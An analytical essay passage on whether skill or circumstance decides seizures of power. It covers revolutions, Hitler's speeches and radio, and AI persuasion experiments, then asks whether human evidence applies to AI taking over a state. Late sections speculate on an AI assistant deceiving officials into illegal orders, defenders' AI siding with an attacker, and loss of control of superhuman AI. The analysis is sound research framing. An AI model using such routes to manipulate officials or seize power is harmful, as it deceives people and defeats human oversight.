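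How much a leader can achieve depends on how close the country already is to the point where support for the opposition grows on its own. In one of Kuran's examples, that point is 20%. Support grows until everyone has joined if people expect more than 20% of the public to back the opposition, and falls to nothing if they expect less. A leader who raises the expected share from 15% to 21% will therefore seem exceptionally skilled, while one who raises it from 5% to 15% achieves nothing lasting.

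Kuran rejects the great man theory, arguing that a whole generation of talented revolutionaries might fail because the public isn't ready. Engels claimed that someone else would have filled Napoleon's role if Napoleon hadn't existed. Kuran objects that a talented leader might join the government instead of leading a revolution.

The shah contributed to his own defeat. He gave the press more freedom and allowed some open trials, partly to head off American pressure over human rights, which made it easier for people to discover how many others opposed him. He then wavered over using force, perhaps because his cancer treatment had affected his judgement. Khomeini's skill probably mattered, but the shah had become unusually easy to beat.

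### Lenin in 1917

Lenin, the person most often cited as someone without whom a revolution would not have happened, did nothing to start the one in February 1917. According to Kuran, he had told an audience in Switzerland early that year that older men like him would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The protests in the capital, Petrograd, began on a day when food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets at the same time. Discipline among the inexperienced troops collapsed when they met the crowds, and the monarchy fell within days.

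The case for Lenin's importance rests on the next eight months. When he returned to Russia in April, several Bolshevik leaders there were willing to give the new Provisional Government conditional support, but he called for its overthrow. In September he sent the party's Central Committee letters demanding an armed rising, which alarmed its members so much that they voted to keep only one copy of the letters. On 10 October the committee voted ten to two for a rising, with Zinoviev and Kamenev against.

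Trotsky came to believe that the October Revolution would have been impossible without Lenin. According to Novack's *From Lenin To Castro*, Trotsky's biographer Isaac Deutscher complained that Trotsky moved back and forth between this view and a conflicting one. But it is consistent to say that the revolution needed both Lenin and a collapsing state. In his Copenhagen speech, which compares the party to an obstetrician, Trotsky comes close to saying both.

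In *The Hero in History* (1943), the American philosopher Sidney Hook distinguishes the eventful man, who changes history because he is in the right place, from the event-making man, who changes it through his own outstanding qualities. Hook uses Russia's 1917 revolutions as a test case and concludes that the February revolution was inevitable but that October depended on Lenin. According to a review of the book in The Spectator (1945), this was because Lenin overcame his own comrades' opposition by the force of his conviction.

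Hook's word "inevitable" is too strong for a revolution that began with several coincidences, although another event might well have brought down a government in that state. His claim about October is more convincing because we know what the other Bolshevik leaders wanted to do. This makes it easier to apply Greenstein's test of whether another person in the same place would have acted the same way, and at least Kamenev would not have.

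The usual reply is that war and the collapse of the state had already made power easy to seize. Szamuely (1970) credits Lenin with forcing his fearful followers to act, but also says that power was "there for the taking". The events of that night support the second point. According to The New York Review of Books, most of the capital's troops stayed neutral, and the few who did not helped the Bolsheviks' Red Guards take the vital points. Taking the city required little military skill, but Lenin had the rarer ability to see that the government had almost no defenders when his own colleagues doubted it.

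The failed uprising of July 1917 shows how much Lenin's success in October depended on the setting. In July, armed workers, soldiers and sailors filled Petrograd and demanded that the soviets, elected councils of workers and soldiers, take power. Lenin hesitated, the movement collapsed, and he fled to Finland. He was presumably just as able then as in October, but conditions changed in between. General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the capital, the government let workers arm themselves against him, and the Bolsheviks won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets.

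Whether Lenin was indispensable also depends on which outcome we ask about. The Provisional Government would probably have fallen without him, but a coalition of socialist parties might well have replaced it. Kamenev wanted such a coalition, and the national congress of soviets voted unanimously to discuss one. The Bolsheviks' main rivals then walked out in protest at the rising, which was still under way. Lenin's personal influence is clearest in how his party came to rule almost alone.

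Even that was not entirely due to Lenin's skill. He held no state office, but he had founded the party, and in September he threatened to resign from its Central Committee. The same threat from a newer member would have carried less weight. The party also did not always follow his judgement. Trotsky insisted that the rising roughly coincide with the soviet congress, which let the Bolsheviks present their seizure of power as the soviets' own.

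### How often civil resistance succeeds

Researchers have also compared hundreds of civil resistance campaigns, in which unarmed people use protests, strikes and boycotts to force political change. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth found that major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded twice as often as violent ones. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that both kinds had done much worse since 2010.

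| Period | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% | 3.2 |
| 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% | About 6 |

Nonviolent campaigns succeed less often than they used to, but their advantage over violent ones, measured by the odds ratio, has grown. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have been smaller, have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, and have faced governments that learned how to divide them. Poor choices by protest organisers can't be the whole explanation, because violent campaigns also succeed less often than before. Selection may have played a part too. If social media lets people launch campaigns with less support, the success rate will fall even if the best-supported campaigns do as well as ever.

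Nonviolent campaigns may succeed more often than violent ones partly because of which movements choose nonviolence, and not only because it is a good strategy. Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021) argue that movements with a large potential following gain more from nonviolent tactics, so nonviolent campaigns may have more potential supporters from the start. Suppose tactics made no difference, popular causes won 60% of the time and narrow causes won 20%. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns and 15% of violent ones had popular causes, their success rates would be 52% and 26%, almost exactly the actual rates for 1900–2006. These proportions are invented, and nonviolence may well help, but the example shows that the difference in success rates isn't enough to prove it.

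### Skills or conditions?

Peter Ackerman, who helped found the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict to spread knowledge of civil resistance, made the most direct case for skill. He raised the question at a conference in Oxford in *Skills or Conditions* (Ackerman, 2007) and later answered it in Peace Magazine's *A Visit with Peter Ackerman and Hardy Merriman*. He said that skills matter more than the ruler's brutality or the country's ethnic divisions or poverty, and that none of those conditions determines the outcome. He cited a study by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, and said Chenoweth and Stephan's work had confirmed it.

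This is useful evidence against the belief that civil resistance works only against mild governments. Its weakness as evidence for skill is that organisers in harsh countries may wait for unusually favourable moments. The flat success rate of coups has the same weakness.

Ackerman's conditions also differ from the ones Skocpol considers decisive. It is hard to tell from a country's poverty and ethnic divisions whether its army will obey on a particular day. Carter's *People Power Since 1980* lists broad popular support and winning over some of the security forces among the conditions for success. Both depend partly on skill and partly on circumstances. *A Checklist for Ending Tyranny* (2016), which sets out Ackerman's approach, says that rulers fall when they no longer have a chain of command to carry out their orders. Skilled protesters may bring that about, but so can a lost war or unpaid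 wages, and a victorious movement may later credit its own strategy.

Discipline is a better test because researchers can observe it during a campaign, before anyone knows who will win. Pinckney, in *Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements*, examines when nonviolent movements stay nonviolent, using data on thousands of violent and nonviolent actions and a close comparison of three campaigns from the "Color Revolutions", a series of mostly post-Soviet uprisings. He finds that repression and, more surprisingly, government concessions consistently lead protesters to use violence. One possible reason for the effect of concessions is that moderates go home after winning them. If 50 of 1,000 protesters favour violence and 600 of the others leave, the share who favour it rises from 5% to 12.5% without anyone changing their mind.

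Discipline therefore depends partly on what the government does, so a movement can lose it without being badly led. Pinckney also finds that inclusive movements without a strict hierarchy tend to be more disciplined, which counts against the idea that a crowd needs a commander. Such movements have no single leader for the government to arrest, an advantage they share with armed groups that have trained deputies.

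Nepal shows that a movement without a recognised leader can succeed and still turn violent. In September 2025, young Nepalis who had organised largely online began mass protests against corruption and a ban on social media. Police killed 19 people on the first day. On the second, protesters burned the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned. The order of events fits Pinckney's finding about repression, but the lack of a hierarchy did not keep these protests peaceful.

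### When structure fails to predict

If conditions decided everything, a good structural model should be able to predict where uprisings will start. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2017) tested models based on four theories of what causes uprisings: grievances, modernisation, the resources available to organisers, and political opportunities such as openings in the regime. The researchers judged each model on cases not used to build it. One measure was the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with an uprising than to a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

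Chenoweth and Ulfelder found that a model based on political opportunities explained uprisings best, though grievances and resources also had some explanatory power. They then used the strongest predictors from all the models to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring and its aftermath, with mixed results. They concluded that researchers should put more emphasis on what people choose to do and less on structural conditions.

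Poor forecasts alone don't support that conclusion, because chance could also produce them. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 countries whose organisers are all equally able. Twenty are fragile and each have a 20% chance of an uprising this year, while the other 80 each have a 1% chance. Even if a model gave every country's risk exactly, about 16 of the 20 fragile countries would usually stay quiet, and the model would score about 0.83 on the measure above. Differences in skill couldn't explain any of the shortfall, because the organisers are equally able.

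The unexplained part can also include structural conditions that nobody has measured. No dataset records the thresholds in Kuran's model or how conscripts feel about their officers, though both are features of the setting. Individual decisions can also matter without reflecting any skill at seizing power. Bouazizi's decision changed history, but he was not trying to overthrow anyone.

Conditions may also matter in some countries and not in others that look the same. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) models a vanguard, a small group of committed revolutionaries, that uses violence to convince the public that hostility to the government is widespread. The model has two equilibria under the same conditions. In one, people are willing to respond to the vanguard, and structural conditions affect how many are likely to join. In the other, nobody expects anyone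 else to respond, so no revolution happens. This could help explain why the conditions for revolution are far more common than revolutions. A vanguard in the second kind of country would fail however well it planned. A researcher comparing it with a successful vanguard elsewhere could easily mistake the difference in expectations for a difference in talent.

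## How far can persuasion carry a bid for power?

Persuasion has probably done less to win power than people tend to think, and it depends heavily on being able to reach the right audience. Hitler's campaign speeches won very few extra votes in the places where he gave them. In written conversations, AI systems now change opinions more than expert human persuaders do, though most of the effect fades within months.

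### Three different tasks

Someone who seeks power may need to change what a large public wants, win over a few people in key posts, or change what people expect others to do. An election campaign depends mainly on changing what the public wants, while a plotter who needs the commander of the capital's garrison has to win over one person. The earlier example of the two colonels shows the role of expectations, since a false radio announcement could bring an officer into a plot he disliked by making him expect a colleague to join.

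We can't infer much about persuading key officials from evidence about persuading the public. A party that wins over any three voters in every hundred may win a close election. But suppose a plot needs three particular officials, each with an independent 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that all three agree is 0.1%. A persuader who doubles each official's chance to 20% raises the joint chance eightfold, to 0.8%, but the plot is still very likely to fail.

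If a plotter needs any three of 50 officials, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, approaching all 50 gives an 89% chance of finding at least three. But about 45 would refuse, and any of them could report the plot. The number of people who could do the same job may therefore matter more than how persuasive the plotter is.

Expectations can change what people do without changing their opinions. A colonel may join a plot he doesn't like because he expects it to succeed. In Kuran's account of revolutions, people who already dislike a government stay at home until they see others protest. Evidence about people's opinions is therefore not enough to predict what they will do.

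### Hitler's speeches

After his attempted coup in Munich failed in November 1923, Hitler decided to seek power through elections. Bavaria and many other German states banned him from speaking in public in 1925. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, and over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before a total of about 4.5 million people. The Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932, and many historians concluded that the speeches had worked.

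Selb and Munzert (2018) tested that conclusion in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, using five national elections between 1930 and 1933. They took the dates and places of Hitler's appearances mainly from a scholarly edition of his speeches and writings, and matched them to election results in about 1,000 counties and boroughs.

Simply comparing places he visited with places he didn't would mislead, because Hitler chose where to speak. He favoured counties with many voters and, once he began to campaign by aeroplane in 1932, counties near an airfield. Selb and Munzert dealt with this in three steps:

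1. They estimated each county's chance of a visit from its number of voters, its previous Nazi vote, how close the party was to gaining or losing a seat there, and other factors. These included earlier visits by Hitler and speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker.
2. They counted a county as visited if its main town lay within 10 km of a speech, and paired it with an unvisited county that had almost the same estimated chance. They left out unvisited counties within a further 10 km, because people there could easily have travelled to hear him.
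3. They compared how much the vote had changed in each pair since the previous election.

For example, if the Nazi vote rose from 5% to 20% in the visited county and from 5% to 19% in the other, the estimated effect of the speech is one percentage point. The other 14 points must have come from something that affected both counties, such as rising unemployment.

Most estimates of the effect of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of all eligible voters, and chance could explain nearly all of them. In July 1932, when the Nazi Party won its largest vote of the democratic period, the estimate was slightly negative. The effect was not clearly larger in counties he visited several times than in counties he visited once, and it did not clearly vary with the size of the crowd.

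Turnout in 1930 was 2.4 percentage points lower near the speeches, one of the few clear effects. The Communists seem to have lost votes there, while the Nazis gained none. Selb and Munzert suggest that violence around Nazi events kept opponents at home, which would be intimidation rather than persuasion.

Hertie School's *Hitler's campaign appearances had little effect on election results* reports an exception in the presidential runoff of April 1932, when Hitler gained an estimated one to two percentage points near the venues where he spoke. President Paul von Hindenburg had won 49.5% in the first round, against 30.1% for Hitler. Hindenburg then limited campaigning to the six days before the runoff and made no appearances himself. Hitler flew around the country and spoke 21 times, up to five times a day.

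We would expect speeches to matter most in a short campaign with only one active candidate, because nobody answers them and voters have little time to forget them. But the gain from Hitler's speeches was far too small to change the result. Hindenburg won by 53% to 36.7%, so even if Hitler had gained another two points in every county, all at Hindenburg's expense, he would still have lost by about 12 points. With five elections tested, there was also roughly a one-in-eight chance that at least one would show a significant positive effect by luck, even if speeches had no effect.

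A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Selb and Munzert count 84 public speeches by Hitler before the election of May 1928 and only slightly more, 92, before that of September 1930. Yet his average audience grew from about 1,900 to 4,900, and his party's vote share from 2.6% to 18.3%. The Great Depression had begun between the two elections, and it may also have caused the larger crowds.

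### What a comparison of counties can miss

This comparison would miss effects that reached the whole country equally. If newspaper reports of a speech in Hamburg won votes in Bavaria, visited and unvisited counties would both have gained. Selb and Munzert think such effects were limited because the public media were mostly hostile to Hitler, the party's own national paper sold few copies, and Germany's press was mostly local. In the detailed results for 1930, the small gains near a speech faded with distance, which also suggests the effects did not spread far. But voters everywhere knew who led the Nazi party, and a county comparison can't measure how much that helped the party.

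A speech may also have persuaded many of its listeners even if it had little effect on the county's vote. Suppose 12,000 people hear a speech in a county with 100,000 voters. Half already support the party, and one in ten of the others switches to it. That would be a considerable effect for one evening, but it would add only 600 votes, or 0.6 percentage points, which this method could easily miss.

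Speeches might also have attracted donors or encouraged party members to work harder. Selb and Munzert found that the party's organisation grew no differently over the following years in places Hitler had visited than elsewhere, but their membership samples were too small to reveal a short burst of recruitment. Their data begin in 1927, when Hitler already led the party, so they can't show how far his oratory had helped him win that position.

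### Two men and a radio network

Hitler became chancellor after his party's share of the vote had fallen. The Nazis won 37.3% in July 1932, but Hindenburg refused to appoint him. In November they won 33.1%. Hindenburg appointed him on 30 January 1933, after negotiations with Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who had campaigned against Hitler on the radio months before. Papen and Hindenburg hoped the arrangement would constrain the Nazis.

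The Nazis' mass support gave Papen a reason to bargain with Hitler, but even at its peak it had not been enough to make Hitler chancellor. He took office in January 1933 after a few people in or near high office changed their minds. That is only weak evidence that Hitler was good at persuading such people, since Papen had a plan of his own and badly misjudged where it would lead.

The appointment also gave Hitler control of the radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two abrupt changes in what the stations broadcast. Until 1929 the stations avoided politics. They then carried news that favoured the government, and almost never let Nazis speak. In the five weeks between Hitler's appointment and the election of March 1933, Nazi officials made 28 broadcasts, 16 of them by Hitler, compared with four in the previous ten years.

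Adena and colleagues estimated radio signal strength in each district and compared it with changes in the Nazi vote. Signal strength made no difference in 1928, when the stations were still apolitical, which suggests that places with good reception weren't already less inclined to vote Nazi.

| Election | What radio broadcast | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government news | 18.2% | 22.3% |
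| March 1933 | Nazi propaganda | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Pro-government radio reduced the Nazis' vote share by about four percentage points in 1930, and their own broadcasts raised it by about three in 1933, roughly a quarter of their gain between November 1932 and March 1933. These effects are larger than those Selb and Munzert found for speeches, although only about a quarter of households had a radio subscription by then. Hitler was presumably no better a speaker in February 1933 than he had been in November, but his new office gave him access to radio that his opponents didn't have. Goebbels saw this at once, writing in his diary that it would now be easy to carry on the fight.

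Radio also brought the party more new members in 1933, but only after the Nazis took control of it. Some of these people may have changed their minds, while others may have joined because they saw that the Nazis were winning. Adena and colleagues have better evidence from the later 1930s on whether radio changed minds. Better reception led to more denunciations and more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper in towns with a history of hostility to Jews, but to fewer of both in towns without that history.

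If listeners had learned only that such acts would go unpunished, the broadcasts should not have made anyone less willing to commit them. Adena and colleagues therefore conclude that at least part of the effect came from changing people's opinions, in one direction or the other. It is still unclear how much of the increase in the hostile towns came from persuasion and how much from a belief that neighbours and officials would approve.

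### Exiles who raised an army

Dippel and Heblich (2018), in *Leadership and Social Movements*, study people who persuaded others to risk their lives, a far greater commitment than voting for a party. After the German revolutions of 1848 and 1849 failed, the authorities drove many of the leaders abroad. Several hundred of them, known as the Forty-Eighters, settled in the United States, where they later campaigned against slavery and recruited soldiers for the Union Army in the Civil War. Almost 95% of Northern soldiers were volunteers, although a private earned less than a farmhand.

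Dippel and Heblich compared 55 towns where at least one Forty-Eighter had settled with about 200 similar towns. Enlistment was two-thirds higher in the towns with Forty-Eighters. The difference was about eight recruits per 100 adult men, which implies roughly 20 per 100 in those towns and 12 in the others.

The Forty-Eighters might have chosen towns where opposition to slavery was already growing. To check this, Dippel and Heblich traced 152 of them to the ships that brought them to America. Most had left in a hurry, without family or a planned destination, so the people they happened to meet on the ten-week voyage influenced where they went. Dippel and Heblich used the fellow passengers' intended destinations as an instrument, much as Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding. The effect estimated with this instrument was about the same as the estimate without it, or slightly larger. Other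 German immigrants who arrived in the same years had no such effect once the researchers accounted for the Forty-Eighters.

About a third of the effect seems to have come through the German-language newspapers and the gymnastic and political clubs that the exiles helped run. Enlistment also rose by about 60% in the two weeks after a Forty-Eighter gave a speech, and by about 50% in the two weeks after one enlisted. These two estimates are less reliable, because the exiles may have spoken or enlisted when war news was already stirring people up. Companies under Forty-Eighter officers lost fewer men to desertion.

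This is good evidence that persuasive individuals can change what people do even when it requires great personal sacrifice. But these individuals had advantages that Hitler lacked on a campaign stop. They had lived among their audience for years, many ran local institutions, and some took the same risk they asked of others. They were also recruiting for a government that wanted soldiers, so their listeners broke no law by enlisting.

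The same leaders had failed in Germany a decade earlier, when they tried to overthrow governments that had their own armies. They may have learned from that defeat, but it probably mattered more that the state was on their side in America.

A more recent experiment found that leaders can also change opinions in small groups. In *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned union leaders to workers' discussions in Myanmar about an upcoming minimum-wage negotiation. The leaders built agreement around the union's preferred policy. Because they were assigned at random, they could not have chosen groups that already agreed with them, but agreeing with a union about wages is much easier than joining an army.

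### What makes AI persuasive

Researchers can test the persuasiveness of AI systems far more thoroughly than that of historical leaders, because they can randomly assign thousands of people to conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots, about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between the average final rating of people the model tried to persuade and that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

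The average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. The points measure movement along a scale, so an effect of ten points doesn't mean one person in ten changed sides. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The table shows how much various changes added.

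| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of the model GPT-4o, probably of similar size | 3.5 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one written message | 2.9 points |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 points |

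Tailoring AI messages to what is known about each person added the least to their persuasiveness, though many people fear this method. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones, and it found no clear advantage for interactive messages either. On interactive messages, the British result is probably more reliable for long conversations, because its experiments were much larger.

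The models persuaded mainly by producing a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 19% of the claims were inaccurate, but this rose to about 30% in the most persuasive combinations. Falsehood itself did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The higher error rate may simply result from pushing a model to produce claims quickly.

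Some of the change lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

Other experiments came closer to a contest for power by testing attitudes to candidates. Lin and colleagues used brief AI conversations to move potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* lists the countries as the United States, Canada and Poland, and reports that factual claims were again the main source of the effect. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first.

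### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing several leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

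| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters' lead over ordinary people was 3.6 points, smaller than the AI's lead over the debaters. No individual reliably beat the AI's average. Among opponents of a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of people.

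Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards and their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. An AI making its case in a short phone call might therefore persuade no better than a good human advocate, though this is a guess because the experiments tested only text. They also ended in May 2026, so they leave out models released since then.

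A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with the AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked with the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked with the canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A campaign would therefore need to reach people shortly before they vote or keep talking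 to them. Hitler's one successful set of speeches also came in the last six days before a vote.

These studies do not show that a chatbot is many times more persuasive than Hitler was. Selb and Munzert measured votes across whole counties, where most people had not heard the speech, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured the opinions of people who had just finished a conversation. The comparison of chatbots with debaters and canvassers is fairer, because everyone had the same task and a similar audience.

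### An official asked to break the law

None of these AI experiments tested whether a persuader could get officials to break the law at personal risk. The biggest sacrifice anyone made was giving away a pound. An officer asked to join a plot may lose his career, freedom or life if he agrees, and he can report the request instead. Earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. A 13-point change in opinion therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a colonel is to obey an illegal order.

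The Forty-Eighters come closest, because they persuaded people to accept serious danger. But a man who enlisted did so openly and could expect his neighbours' respect, while a conspirator has to act in secret, at least at first. An AI also can't march beside the people it persuades, as the Forty-Eighters sometimes did.

The experiments may also understate how much AI could influence an official. They involved short conversations between strangers, whereas an AI assistant might advise the same official every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and that nobody has established whether the effects of repeated conversations with AI accumulate. A trusted assistant might also be able to present an illegal order as a routine one, so that the official never consciously decides whether to break the law. That would mean deceiving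 the official about the facts, which is a different skill from changing someone's mind about a policy.

People could also quickly lose trust in an AI assistant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. Officials who suspected that an assistant worked for one faction would presumably discount its advice too, and might warn their colleagues.

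Private conversations are also a poor way to change what people expect of one another. If an AI separately persuaded a hundred officers that their president should go, each would still need a reason to believe that the other ninety-nine were ready to act. An officer who knew how the AI had persuaded him might not trust what it told him about the others.

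## Does evidence about human plotters apply to highly capable AI?

Much of the evidence from human attempts to seize power should apply as long as an AI needs human soldiers, officials and voters to cooperate. Evidence about how those people behave is useful whoever is trying to win them over. Evidence about the plotters themselves is a worse guide, because an AI may be far more able than any human, and its owner can run thousands of copies of it. No AI has tried to take over a state, so there is little to check this against apart from the experiments on persuasion.

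### Power as something other people give

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues for a narrow definition of intelligence, such as skill with abstract ideas. If intelligence instead meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas of life, the most powerful people would be the most intelligent by definition, and Stalin might have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence in the narrow sense doesn't seem to bring much power, since physicists don't run the world.

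Patel's first main premise is that power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, not because of any great talent for scheming. Patel's second premise is that developers train AI mainly for economically valuable tasks such as coding, which have little to do with gaining power. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but doesn't think this training is likely to produce them.

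Patel also says that a person's IQ only modestly predicts their income, while a country's average IQ strongly predicts how well the country does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. He therefore expects AI-run firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

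The premise about authority fits the history well. Elite officers succeed far more often than other plotters, and Stalin's party office contributed a lot to his rise. The premise about training is weaker, because the persuasion experiments found that newer and larger models were more persuasive even without special training in persuasion. The comparison between countries is weaker still, because wealth and schooling raise IQ scores as well as the reverse.

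The remark about physicists is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose power depends equally on four unrelated things, such as reasoning ability, charm, ambition and luck. Someone with one-in-a-million power would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above average in reasoning ability. In a population of a million, almost 9,000 people would reason better than that, even though reasoning ability matters as much as each of the other three factors.

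*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies to Patel that powerful people get as much intelligence as they can by hiring the physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and an AI could supply its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported that the executives and investors he met at a private conference were visibly much cleverer than average. He called them an "incredibly cherry-picked sample", so his report doesn't tell us much about powerful people in general.

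### Limits outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had separated intelligence from power a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and say that this is what matters for AI's effects on the world. Their argument depends on three claims:

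1. Human ability comes mostly from tools and not from biology, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who are using AI.
2. In many important tasks, people already do about as well as chance allows. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
3. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in laws, organisations and other people's decisions. An AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

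The persuasion experiments count against part of the second claim, because AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did. But nobody in those experiments acted seriously against their own interests, so the prediction remains largely untested.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) agrees that chance limits how good a forecaster can be, but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at the level of the best individual forecasters. Teams of forecasters have since done better than both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought the limit was fixed. They say that better data and tools raise it, and that better AI also helps the human forecasters it is compared with.

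*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in humans who use AI. It points to chess, where for some years a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

Chess shows that ability can go far beyond the human range, but it is a poor model of a coup because a player controls every piece, whereas a plotter's main difficulty is that soldiers may disobey. The comparison with people who use AI also depends on their AI being on their side. If the defenders' systems were working with the attacker, better AI would make the defenders weaker.

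The third claim matters most for seizures of power, and here Narayanan and Kapoor are partly giving advice. They write that many limits on AI are external "and should be", and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A government that followed the advice would be safer, but the advice isn't evidence that governments will follow it. Narayanan (2026) also allows for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave in July, he said the framework is correct unless there is some future discontinuity, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves.

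### Beyond the human range

The studies of kings, officers and presidents all compare people with other people. Among European monarchs, one standard deviation more ability was associated with about 16% more territory. No monarch was anywhere near ten standard deviations above average, so this result can't be used to estimate how much territory a ruler that able would gain.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares expect AI to go far beyond that range. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. One reason is that engineers can enlarge an AI more easily than evolution could enlarge the human head, which has to fit through the birth canal. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, their book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman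 AI.

Their view that intelligence is a source of power relies on comparing species. Humans are weaker than many animals but control what happens to nearly all of them because of what human minds can do. If so, a large enough gap in intelligence matters much more than the small differences between generals would suggest.

This is a serious objection to Patel, because comparisons within one species can't rule it out. But for most of the past 300,000 years, humans had brains about as large as ours and did not dominate the planet. They came to dominate it only after accumulating knowledge and learning to cooperate in large numbers. AI also starts out on machines that humans own and can switch off, whereas chimpanzees never had such control over humans.

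A simple curve shows why evidence about humans can't settle the matter. Suppose an attempt needs both skill and the right setting, as in one of the models described earlier. Let *x* be the plotter's ability, in standard deviations above the average plotter, and let each standard deviation double the odds that the plotter does the job well. If *c* is the chance that the setting allows a well-executed attempt to succeed, then:

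chance of success = *c* × 2^*x* / (1 + 2^*x*)

Suppose *c* is 10% in a hostile setting. The table compares this curve with a straight line through its values for an average plotter and for a plotter two standard deviations above average. In the last column, *c* rises to 90% for an actor more than eight standard deviations above average, because that actor no longer needs the people whose refusal made the setting hostile.

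| Ability above average | Straight line | Levels off | Crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 14% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 90% |

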